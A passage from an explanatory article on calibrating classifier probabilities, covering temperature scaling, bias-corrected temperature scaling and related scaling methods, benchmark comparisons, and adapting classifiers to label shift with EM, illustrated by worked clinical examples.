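Suppose the calibration set contains 100 patients, all with logits of 2 for a cold, 1 for influenza and 0 for pneumonia, and that 51 have a cold, 30 have influenza and 19 have pneumonia. The average logit of the true class is 0.51 × 2 + 0.30 × 1 = 1.32. At $T = 1$ the expected logit is 1.58, which is too high, and at $T = 4$ it is 1.16, which is too low. At $T = 2$ it is 1.32, so the fitted temperature is 2.

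A computer can find the temperature in the same way, by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. Berta and colleagues use this method, called bisection, in the CalArena benchmark. Guo and colleagues used a different optimiser, which needed about ten iterations and took a fraction of a second.

The fitted temperature also makes the NLL equal to the average entropy of the predictions. The entropy, $-\sum_k q_k \ln q_k$, is the NLL that would result if the predicted probabilities were correct. For the 100 patients, the average entropy at $T = 1$ is 0.83 but the NLL is 1.09, a sign of overconfidence. At $T = 2$, both are 1.02.

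Mattei and Loureiro prove that $L(\beta)$ is convex, meaning that its curve never bends downwards, so a search cannot get stuck in a false minimum. They also prove that the minimum is unique if the network misclassifies at least one calibration example. For the minimum to lie at a positive temperature, the true class must also have a higher logit, on average, than the mean of all the classes, as it does in any useful network.

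If the network classifies every calibration example correctly, the NLL keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, so the method would make every prediction fully confident. This can easily happen with a small calibration set. Mattei and Loureiro mention two remedies. One is to forbid temperatures below 1, which also prevents the method from correcting underconfidence. The other is to smooth the labels or probabilities slightly, which keeps the temperature above zero.

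The optimisation problem in TS is easy, but software can still fail to solve it. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, tested three implementations of TS on 1,365 combinations of model and tabular data. The original code by Guo and colleagues often failed to converge and raised the NLL by an average of 0.028, while the other two implementations lowered it by 0.012 and 0.015. Guo and colleagues fixed the problem after learning of it.

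### How a temperature changes the predictions

Mattei and Loureiro prove that raising the temperature never lowers the entropy of a prediction. They also cite a stronger result that Marshall and Olkin derived in 1965. It implies that raising the temperature cannot increase the probability of the top class or the combined probability of the top two classes, the top three, and so on. Most other measures of uncertainty therefore move in the same direction as the entropy.

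A second result applies when the original probability vector $p$ has a single most likely class and no zeros. Among all probability vectors $q$ with a required entropy, TS then produces the one closest to $p$. Distance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum_k q_k \ln(q_k/p_k)$, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another.

Guo and colleagues instead derive TS from the calibration set. They look for the probabilities for the calibration examples that have the highest total entropy while satisfying the condition on the average logit, and the solution is TS. In this sense, TS uses the average logit of the true class and assumes nothing else about the labels.

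This is also its main limitation. Suppose that 60 of the 100 patients had a cold, 12 influenza and 28 pneumonia. The average logit of the true class would still be 0.60 × 2 + 0.12 × 1 = 1.32, so the fitted temperature would still be 2. TS would give influenza a probability of 0.31, although only 12% of the patients had it.

Another rule for fitting the temperature has the same limitation. In 2023, Clarté and colleagues proposed choosing the temperature at which the average confidence equals the accuracy. For these patients, that temperature would be about 1.28. It would give a cold the correct probability, 0.60, but influenza would get 0.27, still more than twice its frequency.

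TS can even introduce a systematic bias. Suppose a network gives class A a probability of 0.90 on half of the inputs, of which 78% are A, and 0.02 on the other half, of which 14% are A. The network is overconfident, but its average probability for A is 0.46, which matches the true frequency. The fitted temperature is about 2, which changes the two probabilities to 0.75 and 0.125. Both are closer to the true frequencies, but their average has fallen to 0.44. Mattei and Loureiro warn more generally that a temperature can affect the average class probabilities in unexpected ways, even though its effect on each prediction is simple.

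### Adding a bias for each class

BCTS gives each class its own bias $b_k$:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T + b_j}}$$

Bias-corrected temperature scaling has $K + 1$ parameters, but one is redundant. Adding the same constant to every bias doesn't change the predicted probabilities, so one bias can be fixed at zero.

Suppose the clinic uses $T = 2$ and biases of −0.6 for cold, 0.2 for influenza and 0 for pneumonia. The patient's logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.4, 0.7 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.33, 0.45 and 0.22. The predicted class has changed from cold to influenza. In general, class $i$ is ahead of class $j$ after the correction if

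$$z_i - z_j > T\,(b_j - b_i)$$

For cold and influenza, the right-hand side is 2 × (0.2 + 0.6) = 1.6. The patient's logit for cold is only 1 higher than the logit for influenza, so influenza gets the higher probability. If the gap were 2, the model would still predict a cold.

BCTS can therefore raise or lower accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro prove that any extension of TS that is linear in the logits carries this risk. Such a correction can keep the predicted class for every possible set of logits only if it is equivalent to TS. In particular, its biases must all be equal, because unequal biases would break the tie between classes when an input's logits are all equal.

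The biases can also be read as multipliers, since $q_k$ is proportional to $e^{b_k} p_k^{1/T}$, where $p_k$ is the original probability. With $T = 1$, this is the adjustment to new class frequencies from the outbreak example, with $e^{b_k}$ in place of the importance weight. Suppose the clinic's network was trained on data in which every pneumonia case appeared three times, and that it is calibrated for those data. Then a bias of $-\ln 3$, or −1.10, for pneumonia corrects its probabilities exactly, which no temperature alone could do.

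### Why the biases remove systematic bias

The NLL of BCTS is

$$L(\beta, b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\Bigl[\ln \sum_k e^{\beta z_{ik} + b_k} - \beta z_{i y_i} - b_{y_i}\Bigr]$$

The first term in the brackets is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions, which is convex. The other two terms are linear. The whole expression is therefore convex in $\beta$ and the biases together, so any local minimum is also the global minimum.

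Differentiating with respect to $b_k$ gives the average corrected probability of class $k$ minus the share of examples that belong to it. At the minimum this difference is zero:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i q_{ik} = \frac{n_k}{n} \quad \text{for every class } k,$$

where $n_k$ is the number of calibration examples in class $k$. The fitted biases thus remove all systematic bias on the calibration set. The condition on the average logit holds as well, now with the BCTS probabilities. TS has no parameter that could enforce the new condition, so it satisfies it only by coincidence. For the 100 patients of whom 60 have a cold, 12 influenza and 28 pneumonia, BCTS outputs exactly 0.60, 0.12 and 0.28.

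On new data from the same distribution, the match is only approximate. If a class makes up 10% of the population, its share of a calibration set of 1,000 examples will typically be off by about one percentage point, and the fitted biases reproduce this error. A class with no calibration examples causes a more serious problem, which TS does not have. The condition requires the class's average predicted probability to be zero, so its bias falls without limit during fitting and its predicted probability approaches zero for every input.

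The A/B example from the discussion of calibration error shows the difference between the two methods. Suppose its 100 inputs are the calibration set. Every prediction has a confidence of 0.8, and 80 are right. TS gives every prediction the same confidence $c$, so the NLL is $-(0.8 \ln c + 0.2 \ln(1-c))$. The minimum is at $c = 0.8$, which the classifier already outputs, so the fitted temperature is 1 and TS changes nothing.

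For BCTS, only the difference $d = z_A - z_B$ between the two logits matters. It is $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386$ on the 50 inputs that the classifier assigns to A and −1.386 on the 50 that it assigns to B. The true frequencies of A are 0.7 and 0.1, which correspond to differences of $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847$ and $\ln(0.1/0.9) = -2.197$. A straight line through the two points gives the correction:

$$d' = 1.098\,d - 0.675$$

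This is BCTS with $T = 1/1.098 = 0.91$, a bias of −0.675 for A and no bias for B. The corrected probabilities of A are 0.7 and 0.1, so the classifier is calibrated, and the NLL falls from 0.500 to 0.468. The average probability of A is 0.4, which matches the 40 inputs that are A. The correction is exact because the classifier has only two distinct outputs and BCTS has two free parameters when there are two classes. A network with many distinct outputs usually still has some calibration error after BCTS, even though its average probabilities are right.

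### Platt, vector and matrix scaling

With two classes, BCTS is the same as Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999 for support vector machines. Platt scaling feeds the classifier's score $s$ into a logistic regression, which outputs $1/(1 + e^{-(as + c)})$ as the probability of the first class. If $s$ is the first class's logit minus the second's, then $a$ is $1/T$ and $c$ is the first class's bias minus the second's.

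Guo and colleagues describe three ways to extend Platt scaling to more classes. The simplest is TS, which drops the constant. Vector scaling (VS) gives each class its own multiplier and bias. Matrix scaling computes each corrected logit from all of the original logits, so a high logit for influenza could lower the corrected logit for pneumonia. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar also tested no-bias vector scaling, which keeps the multipliers of VS but drops the biases. All four methods fit their parameters by minimizing the NLL on the calibration set.

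| Method | Corrected logit of class $k$ | Parameters | With 10 classes | With 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS | $z_k/T$ | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| No-bias vector scaling | $w_k z_k$ | $K$ | 10 | 1,000 |
| BCTS | $z_k/T + b_k$ | $K + 1$ | 11 | 1,001 |
| VS | $w_k z_k + b_k$ | $2K$ | 20 | 2,000 |
| Matrix scaling | $\sum_j W_{kj} z_j + b_k$ | $K(K + 1)$ | 110 | 1,001,000 |

TS is a special case of every other method in the table. BCTS is VS with all multipliers equal, and VS is matrix scaling with each corrected logit depending only on the original logit of the same class. BCTS and no-bias vector scaling have almost the same number of parameters, but neither is a special case of the other.

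Every method with a free bias for each class satisfies the condition on average probabilities, so VS and matrix scaling also remove systematic bias on the calibration set. No-bias vector scaling satisfies a different condition for each class:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_{ik}\, q_{ik} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\, y_i = k} z_{ik}$$

This matches averages weighted by the logits, which does not guarantee that the plain averages match.

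Another drawback of the separate multipliers is that no-bias vector scaling and VS may give different results with logits than with the logarithms of the probabilities. TS and BCTS give the same result with either. In the A/B example, suppose the classifier's logits are 0.693 for the predicted class and −0.693 for the other. The corrected difference between the logits is then the sum of the two multipliers times ±0.693, which is equally large for both halves of the data, so no-bias vector scaling can do no more than TS. If it instead uses the logarithms of the same classifier's probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, multipliers of 1.47 for A and 0.73 for B calibrate the classifier exactly. Matrix scaling on log-probabilities is called Dirichlet calibration.

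*probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty in machine learning, notes that VS can correct class-dependent errors that a single temperature cannot. BCTS can correct some of these errors too, but it applies the same multiplier to every class. If a network were overconfident about colds and underconfident about pneumonia, BCTS could correct the average probability of each illness but would have to use a compromise temperature for both. Guo and colleagues found that the multipliers VS learned for their networks were nearly equal, which suggests that one temperature is often enough.

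### When is a correction of this form exact?

Suppose that, in a two-class problem, the difference $d$ between the logits follows a normal distribution within each class. The means are $m_A$ and $m_B$, the variance $v$ is the same for both, and the class frequencies are $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$. By Bayes' rule, the calibrated difference is

$$d' = \frac{m_A - m_B}{v}\,d - \frac{m_A^2 - m_B^2}{2v} + \ln\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_B}$$

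This is a straight line, so BCTS can correct the network exactly. For example, with means of 4 and −2, a variance of 12 and equally common classes, the slope is 0.5 and the constant is −0.5. TS is exact only if the constant is zero, which, for equally common classes, requires the two means to be equally far from zero on opposite sides.

If the variances differ, the formula gains a term in $d^2$, and no method in the table is exact. Berta and colleagues derive the general result for a simple classifier whose inputs are normally distributed within each class. With more than two classes, matrix scaling is exact if the spread is the same in every class; otherwise the correction needs squares and products of the logits. Even normally distributed data can therefore require more than a temperature and biases. Real logits need not be normally distributed, however, so this does not prove that BCTS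 is too simple for a given network.

The more flexible methods need more calibration data, so several researchers have added penalties on large parameters. Berta and colleagues first apply TS and then fit the biases, the changes to the multipliers and the cross-class terms, each with its own penalty. The penalties weaken as the calibration set grows, so the result stays close to TS when there is little data and can move towards full matrix scaling when there is more.

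### Where the methods come from

Guo and colleagues introduced TS as a calibration method for neural networks in 2017 and knew of no earlier use for this purpose. Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the inverse temperature to test two-class predictions. A fitted value below 1 means, in Cox's words, that the "probabilities vary too much".

The BCTS formula also appeared in speech research before it had that name. Van Leeuwen and van Doremalen (2016), in *Calibration of Phone Likelihoods in Automatic Speech Recognition*, multiplied a network's log-likelihoods for 42 speech sounds by one number and added a separate offset for each sound. They credit this correction to a 2006 publication by Brümmer and van Leeuwen on identifying languages. In one test, van Leeuwen and van Doremalen summed the network's scores for short slices of audio over each sound,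 which made the totals far too confident. The fitted multiplier was 0.16, equivalent to a temperature of about 6. With parameters fitted on a different test set, the correction lowered the log loss, averaged equally over the sounds, from 1.08 to 0.28. They also point out that the correction does not affect how well the scores separate any two sounds. The corrected difference between two scores always rises with the original difference, which is true of BCTS but not of VS.

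The name BCTS comes from a January 2019 preprint by Shrikumar and Kundaje, *Calibration with Bias-Corrected Temperature Scaling Improves Domain Adaptation Under Label Shift*. They wanted to estimate new class frequencies from unlabelled data with an existing algorithm that relies on a classifier's probabilities, but found that TS often left a systematic bias that made the estimates worse. VS has bias terms, but Guo and colleagues had reported that it tended to overfit. They therefore proposed BCTS, an intermediate method with the single temperature of TS and the bias terms of VS. The 2020 publication with Alexandari grew out of this preprint.

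## Which correction works best when the data do not change?

The best correction depends on the measure, the network and the size of the calibration set. Temperature scaling (TS) does about as well as more flexible corrections on top-label calibration error. Corrections with a separate bias for each class usually do better than TS on measures of the whole probability vector, if the calibration set is large enough for the number of classes.

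### Why temperature scaling became the default

Guo and colleagues compared TS with vector scaling (VS), matrix scaling and three methods that replace the predicted probabilities with a step function. They used 19 combinations of network and dataset, with between 2 and 1,000 classes, and measured the top-label expected calibration error (ECE) with 15 bins. TS matched or beat VS in 16 of the 19, but the differences were usually small, with a median of 0.07 percentage points. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, the ECE fell from 16.53% to 1.26% with TS and to 1.32% with VS.

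Matrix scaling did far worse when there were many classes. On the same ResNet, it raised the ECE to 25.49%. With 100 classes, it has 10,100 parameters, but the calibration set held only 5,000 images, so it overfitted, meaning that it fitted chance patterns in those images that did not recur in the test set. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, matrix scaling did not converge.

VS is more general than TS, but fitting it gave nearly the same correction, so Guo and colleagues concluded that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional". TS also leaves accuracy unchanged, and on CIFAR-100 it was at least 100 times faster to fit than VS. Berta and colleagues report in the CalArena benchmark that TS has since become the most widely used correction for multi-class problems.

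The argument from VS is incomplete. Because its multipliers are nearly equal, VS is almost the same as bias-corrected temperature scaling (BCTS), but it reduces to TS only if its biases are equal too. Top-label ECE is a poor test of whether the biases are equal, because errors for different classes can cancel, as in the earlier example with classes A and B.

### What the biases add

Alexandari and colleagues tested BCTS and three related corrections on data with the same class frequencies as the calibration set. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they trained ten networks each and ran ten trials per network. For diabetic retinopathy, they used a network that grades photographs of the retina from 0 (healthy) to 4, and split 3,514 labelled images into a calibration set and a test set in 100 different ways. The table gives the median negative log-likelihood (NLL) and ECE with the largest calibration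 sets, which had 8,000 images for CIFAR-10, 10,000 for CIFAR-100 and 1,500 for retinopathy:

| Correction | CIFAR-10 NLL | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 NLL | CIFAR-100 ECE | Retinopathy NLL | Retinopathy ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.299 | 2.7% | 1.727 | 20.0% | 0.638 | 8.7% |
| TS | 0.292 | 1.0% | 1.281 | 3.2% | 0.568 | 3.9% |
| No-bias vector scaling | 0.276 | 0.9% | 1.234 | 2.3% | 0.539 | 2.0% |
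| BCTS | 0.272 | 0.9% | 1.227 | 2.9% | 0.509 | 2.1% |
| VS | 0.272 | 1.0% | 1.224 | 2.5% | 0.509 | 2.0% |

BCTS had a lower NLL than TS on all three datasets. On retinopathy, TS lowered the NLL by 0.070, and BCTS lowered it by a further 0.059. On CIFAR-10, TS lowered it by 0.007, and BCTS by a further 0.020. Neither method changes the refinement error, so these reductions come from better calibration.

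The ECE ranks the methods differently. On CIFAR-100, BCTS had a lower NLL than no-bias vector scaling but a higher ECE, possibly because the network was more overconfident about some classes than others. Correcting that takes a separate multiplier for each class, and BCTS has only a single temperature. VS, which has both multipliers and biases, beat BCTS on both measures on CIFAR-100.

Alexandari and colleagues also measured systematic bias on CIFAR-10 by comparing the average predicted probabilities on test images with the true class frequencies. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint and is zero if they are identical. In the A/B example, where the average predictions are (0.5, 0.5) and the true frequencies are (0.4, 0.6), the divergence is about 0.005.

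BCTS and VS had significantly less systematic bias than TS and no-bias vector scaling. Since no-bias vector scaling has almost as many parameters as BCTS, the improvement must come from the bias terms, not from extra flexibility in general. Much of the benefit also carried over from the calibration set to new images.

The choice of measure only partly explains why class-specific terms mattered more here than in Guo and colleagues' experiments. In *Structured Matrix Scaling*, Berta and colleagues report log loss on CIFAR-10 for five types of network that Guo and colleagues also tested. For the four deeper networks, VS lowered log loss by at most 0.008 more than TS did. For the old five-layer LeNet, VS lowered it by 0.076 and TS by only 0.023. So even by log loss, a single temperature is nearly sufficient for some networks but not for others.

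### How structured scaling limits overfitting

Matrix scaling can reproduce any correction that TS, BCTS or VS can make, so its poor results come from overfitting. Dirichlet calibration applies matrix scaling to log-probabilities and tries to prevent overfitting by penalizing large biases and large cross-class weights, which determine how much one class's logit affects another's.

These penalties were not enough in Berta and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100. Across five networks, TS lowered the log loss by 0.13 to 0.96, while Dirichlet calibration raised it by 0.17 to 1.20 and matrix scaling without penalties raised it by 8 to 38. Dirichlet calibration might have done better if the penalties had been tuned for each dataset, as its inventors recommend, but Berta and colleagues used a fixed default in their main comparison because the method was slow.

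Berta and colleagues' own penalized method, outlined earlier, is called structured matrix scaling. It has three steps:

1. Fit TS and divide the logits by the temperature. This puts networks with different levels of confidence on a common scale, so that a given penalty has a similar effect on each. Slight smoothing of the probabilities keeps the temperature above zero.
2. Compute a new logit for each class $k$ from the rescaled logits $z$:

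$$z'_k = (1 + v_k)\,z_k + \sum_{j \neq k} M_{kj}\,z_j + b_k$$

3. Choose the changes to the multipliers $v$, the cross-class weights $M$ and the biases $b$ that minimize the NLL plus three penalties. With $K$ classes and $n$ calibration examples, the quantity to minimize is

$$\text{NLL} + \frac{K}{n}\sum_k b_k^2 + \frac{K}{n}\sum_k v_k^2 + \frac{K(K-1)}{n}\sum_{j \neq k} M_{kj}^2$$

Setting $v$, $M$ and $b$ to zero gives ordinary TS, so stronger penalties keep the correction closer to TS. With 10 classes and 1,000 examples, the penalty weight is 0.01 for the biases and multipliers and 0.09 for the cross-class weights. With 10,000 examples, all three penalty weights are ten times smaller. With 100 classes and 5,000 examples, the penalty weights are 0.02 and 1.98, so the cross-class weights stay close to zero unless the data strongly support them.

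Structured vector scaling is the same method without $M$. Removing $v$ as well would leave BCTS with a penalty on the biases and a temperature fitted in advance.

Berta and colleagues tested these methods on 1,365 combinations of model and tabular data with more than two classes. The table shows the average change in log loss, where negative values are improvements:

| Correction | Change in log loss |
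|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | −0.0210 |
| Structured vector scaling | −0.0174 |
| TS | −0.0148 |
| Dirichlet calibration | −0.0089 |
| VS | −0.0053 |
| Matrix scaling | +0.0642 |

Structured matrix scaling was the only method that beat all the others by a statistically significant margin. Its success does not seem to depend on careful tuning. Berta and colleagues searched for better penalty weights on 33 of the 65 datasets, but when tested on the other 32, the tuned weights did no better than the simple ones above.

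### Rankings in CalArena

CalArena is the largest comparison so far, with 1,791 experiments, of which 632 have more than two classes. Each experiment takes the saved predictions of one model on one dataset, fits every correction to the same calibration set and scores it on the same test set. All corrections use default settings. They take probabilities as input because many models don't provide logits. The main ranking uses the win rate, the share of competing methods that a correction beats on Brier score, averaged over experiments.

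Structured matrix scaling ranked first on average over the three main multi-class benchmarks, followed by structured vector scaling and then VS. Its lead was clearest on image models, where its win rate was close to 0.95, compared with below 0.2 for the uncorrected models. On recent tabular models, most of which had few classes, it was level with VS and a spline method that corrects one class at a time.

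The next table gives the average reduction in Brier score, multiplied by 100. ImageNet has its own column because CalArena treats it as a separate benchmark:

| Correction | Older tabular models | Recent tabular models | Image models | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | 0.63 | 0.02 | 5.17 | not run |
| Structured vector scaling | 0.52 | 0.02 | 4.80 | 0.33 |
| VS | 0.50 | 0.00 | 4.83 | 0.00 |
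| Ensemble TS | 0.42 | 0.00 | 4.06 | 0.42 |
| TS | 0.41 | −0.02 | 4.09 | 0.32 |
| Dirichlet calibration | 0.36 | −0.01 | 0.06 | not run |
| Matrix scaling | −0.04 | −0.06 | −10.12 | not run |

Matrix scaling had a win rate close to that of TS, but on all three benchmarks where it was run, its average Brier score was worse than with no correction. This can happen because a win rate counts a large loss the same as a narrow one.

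The image column covers only 20 experiments on six datasets, so its averages are uncertain. The same researchers created CalArena and structured scaling. They used default settings, which may put methods that need tuning, such as Dirichlet calibration, at a disadvantage. They have published the predictions and code, so others can check the rankings.

On ImageNet, class-specific parameters brought little or no benefit. Berta and colleagues did not run the methods with cross-class weights because they would have needed about a million parameters. The best performer was Ensemble TS, which uses fitted weights to average the TS prediction, the original prediction and equal probabilities for all classes. Structured vector scaling gave almost the same results as TS, as expected with strong penalties. VS did not improve the Brier score and raised the log loss by 0.043.

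VS did even worse on ImageNet with raw logits as input. BCTS avoids this problem because it gives the same result with logits or log-probabilities.

### Where does BCTS rank?

BCTS is not among the multi-class methods in CalArena, but its two-class form, Platt scaling on logits, ranked in the top three of 19 two-class corrections. It reduced the Brier score, multiplied by 100, by an average of 0.30 on older tabular models, 0.25 on recent ones and 3.39 on image models, compared with 0.24, 0.14 and 2.81 for TS. The advantage of the bias is less clear by log loss, on which TS did slightly better for older tabular models and image models.

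With more classes, the rank of BCTS can only be inferred from similar methods. BCTS lies between TS and VS in flexibility, so its results are probably close to theirs. This would make it somewhat better than TS on most image datasets but possibly worse on ImageNet. It could also beat both, as it did in Alexandari and colleagues' tests with their smallest calibration sets for CIFAR-10 and retinopathy. With 500 retinopathy images, for example, the NLL was 0.570 for TS, 0.513 for BCTS and 0.518 for VS.

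### Do simple problems need a quadratic correction?

All of these methods except ensemble TS compute the corrected logits as linear functions of the original ones. Berta and colleagues argue that this is too restrictive even for a simple two-class problem in which the difference $d$ between the logits is normally distributed within each class. A linear correction is exact there only if $d$ has the same variance in both classes.

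Suppose that classes A and B are equally common, that $d$ has mean 2 and variance 4 in class A, and that it has mean −1 and variance 1 in class B. Bayes' rule then gives the calibrated difference

$$d' = 0.375\,d^2 + 1.5\,d - 0.693$$

The true probability of A falls from 0.33 at $d = 0$ to 0.10 at $d = -2$, then rises back to 0.33 at $d = -4$, because very low values are more typical of the class with the wider spread. A straight line cannot reproduce this fall and rise. This may matter little in practice, however, since only about 0.1% of inputs have a value below −4.

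In tests on 2,184 combinations of a model and a two-class tabular dataset, a quadratic correction lowered the Brier score by an average of 0.0034, compared with 0.0026 for Platt scaling and 0.0018 for temperature scaling. In CalArena, the quadratic correction had the best average rank on two-class problems. But its average Brier score matched Platt scaling's on recent tabular models and was slightly worse on image models.

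With $K > 2$ classes, a full quadratic correction has $K^3 + K^2 + K$ parameters, or 1,110 for ten classes. Berta and colleagues did not test it because linear matrix scaling already overfits.

### How many calibration examples do the biases need?

None of these studies gives a minimum number of examples per class, but a standard statistical approximation provides a rough guide. If the correction has the right form, each parameter fitted on a large calibration set of $n$ examples raises the expected NLL on new data by about $1/(2n)$. BCTS has $K - 1$ more free parameters than TS, so its biases add about $(K-1)/(2n)$, which is roughly 0.005 with an average of 100 examples per class and 0.02 with 25. The biases are worthwhile if they remove more calibration error than this.

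The approximation agrees well with Alexandari and colleagues' results. It predicts that increasing the CIFAR-100 calibration set from 7,000 to 10,000 images lowers the NLL of BCTS by 0.002, and the measured drop was 0.003. For VS on CIFAR-10, it predicts a drop of about 0.004 when the set grows from 2,000 to 8,000 images, which matches the measured drop.

On the paper's three datasets, the biases reduced error enough to be worth adding with about 10 to 20 examples per class. But the approximation behind this estimate is unreliable for such small samples, and the paper's smallest calibration sets averaged 70 to 200 images per class. About 100 per class is a more cautious target.

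ImageNet is a harder case for BCTS. Guo and colleagues had 25 calibration images for each of the 1,000 classes, so estimating the biases would add about 0.02 to the log loss. TS lowered the log loss by 0.035 and 0.047 on the two ImageNet networks in the study of structured scaling. BCTS would lose about half of this improvement unless its biases also removed a similar amount of error. VS has about twice as many parameters as BCTS, and its log loss was higher than that of TS by 0.042 and 0.032. In CalArena the gap was 0.083 across eight networks, so the approximation may underestimate how much the extra parameters raise the log loss.

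Averages over classes also hide errors on rare classes. The accuracy of a class's bias depends mainly on how many examples of that class the calibration set contains. With $m$ examples of a rare class, the standard error of its bias is at least about $1/\sqrt{m}$. This is 0.1 for 100 examples, which changes the class's odds by about 10%, and 0.5 for four examples, which can multiply or divide the odds by 1.6. The error is larger if the network is confident about most inputs, because those inputs provide little information about the bias.

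Such errors barely affect the overall NLL or ECE. In the retinopathy data, 73% of the images were healthy, so a calibration set of 500 had only about 135 images across the four grades of disease combined. BCTS still had a much lower overall NLL than TS, but Alexandari and colleagues do not report results for each grade.

A class may also be missing from the calibration set altogether. If it makes up 0.3% of the population, there is a 5% chance that 1,000 random examples include none. As noted earlier, BCTS would then push its probability towards zero. The penalty in structured scaling prevents this. Setting the derivative with respect to $b_k$ to zero gives a new condition on the average probabilities:

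$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i q_{ik} - \frac{n_k}{n} = -\frac{2K}{n}\,b_k$$

Here $q_{ik}$ is the corrected probability of class $k$ for example $i$, and $n_k$ is the number of calibration examples in that class. Suppose there are ten classes and TS gives the missing class an average probability of 0.3%. If only the biases can change, the missing class's fitted bias is about −0.13, and its average probability falls only to 0.26%.

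However, the penalty also shrinks biases needed to correct the network, so some systematic bias remains. With ten classes and 1,000 examples, a class with a fitted bias of −1 still has an average predicted probability two percentage points above its share of the calibration set. With 10,000 examples, the same bias leaves a gap of 0.2 points.

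## How is a classifier adapted to new class frequencies?

Under label shift, a classifier can be adapted without retraining. If the new class frequencies are known, Bayes' rule converts each calibrated probability into the correct probability for the target data. Otherwise, the frequencies can be estimated from unlabelled target data. One approach finds the frequencies that make the target data most probable. Another uses the classifier's confusion matrix, a table of how often it predicts each class when each class is true.

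### When the new frequencies are known

Label shift leaves the distribution of inputs within each class unchanged. Bayes' rule gives one expression for this distribution in the source and another in the target, and the two must be equal:

$$\frac{P(y=k \mid x)\,P(x)}{P(y=k)} = \frac{Q(y=k \mid x)\,Q(x)}{Q(y=k)}$$

Solving for the target probability gives

$$Q(y=k \mid x) = \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} \cdot \frac{Q(y=k)}{P(y=k)} \cdot P(y=k \mid x)$$

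The first factor would be hard to compute for an input such as a photograph, but it is the same for every class. It therefore drops out when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Let $p_k$ be the calibrated probability of class $k$, $\pi_k$ its source frequency and $\pi'_k$ its target frequency. The adapted probability is then

$$p'_k = \frac{w_k\,p_k}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j}, \qquad w_k = \frac{\pi'_k}{\pi_k},$$

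where $w_k$ is the importance weight.

Suppose the prevalence of a disease rises from 10% to 40%, and a patient's calibrated probability of having it is 0.30. The weight is 0.4/0.1 = 4 for the disease and 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 for its absence. Multiplying gives 0.30 × 4 = 1.20 and 0.70 × 0.67 = 0.47, so the adapted probability is 1.20/(1.20 + 0.47) = 0.72.

The same correction applies when researchers choose the training frequencies themselves. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the example of a case-control study in which half the participants have a disease. If a classifier trained on the study is used at a clinic where only 2% of patients have the disease, the correction changes a predicted probability of 0.90 to 0.16.

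### Estimating unknown frequencies by maximum likelihood

A clinic in the middle of an outbreak does not know the new prevalence of the disease. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia classifier trained when 0.1% of patients had the illness. In January, it predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients. The true figure may well be higher, because the classifier's predictions for unclear X-rays still reflect the old, lower prevalence. Averaging its probabilities instead of counting its predicted labels would not solve the problem, since the probabilities also reflect the old prevalence.

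Maximum-likelihood label shift (MLLS) looks for the class frequencies that make the unlabelled target inputs most probable. Under label shift, the probability of an input $x_i$ in the target is the sum over classes of $\pi'_k P(x_i \mid y=k)$. Applying Bayes' rule again turns this into $P(x_i) \sum_k \pi'_k\, p_{ik}/\pi_k$, where $p_{ik}$ is the calibrated probability of class $k$ for input $i$. The factor $P(x_i)$ does not depend on the unknown frequencies, so for $N$ target inputs the quantity to maximise is

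$$\ell(\pi') = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \sum_k \frac{\pi'_k}{\pi_k}\,p_{ik},$$

subject to the frequencies being at least zero and summing to 1. The formula needs only the classifier's probabilities and the source frequencies, so nobody has to model what the inputs of each class look like.

Saerens and colleagues maximise this likelihood with expectation maximisation (EM), a general method for problems with missing data. Here the missing data are the target labels. The algorithm starts with the source frequencies as its estimate and repeats two steps:

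1. Adapt every input's probabilities to the current estimate, using the Bayes correction.
2. Average the adapted probabilities of each class over the target inputs. These averages are the new estimate.

Suppose the source prevalence is 0.2 and four new patients have calibrated probabilities of 0.05, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The first pass leaves the probabilities unchanged, since the estimate still equals the source prevalence. Their average is 1.85/4 = 0.46, which becomes the new estimate. Adapting the original probabilities to a prevalence of 0.46 raises all four, and their average is now 0.64. The table shows the adapted probabilities at each stage:

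| Estimated prevalence | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Patient 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| 0.87 (final) | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The steps get smaller, and the estimate settles near 0.87 after nearly 20 rounds. At that point, the average adapted probability equals the estimated prevalence, so another round changes nothing. Larger datasets do not necessarily need more rounds. Saerens and colleagues needed at most five on simulated test sets of 1,000 cases.

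They also tried the method on three small medical datasets. They trained neural networks on equal numbers of cases from two classes and tested them on data with a 20:80 split. On the diabetes dataset, EM raised the accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3%. Correcting with the true frequencies would have given 78.3%, so EM achieved most of the possible gain.

### Why EM cannot stop at a false maximum

Saerens and colleagues warned that EM might stop at a local maximum, a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Alexandari and colleagues prove that this cannot happen, because the log-likelihood is concave, meaning that its graph never bends upwards. The proof has three parts:

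- For each input, $\sum_k (\pi'_k/\pi_k)\,p_{ik}$ is a linear function of the unknown frequencies, since $p_{ik}$ and $\pi_k$ are fixed numbers.
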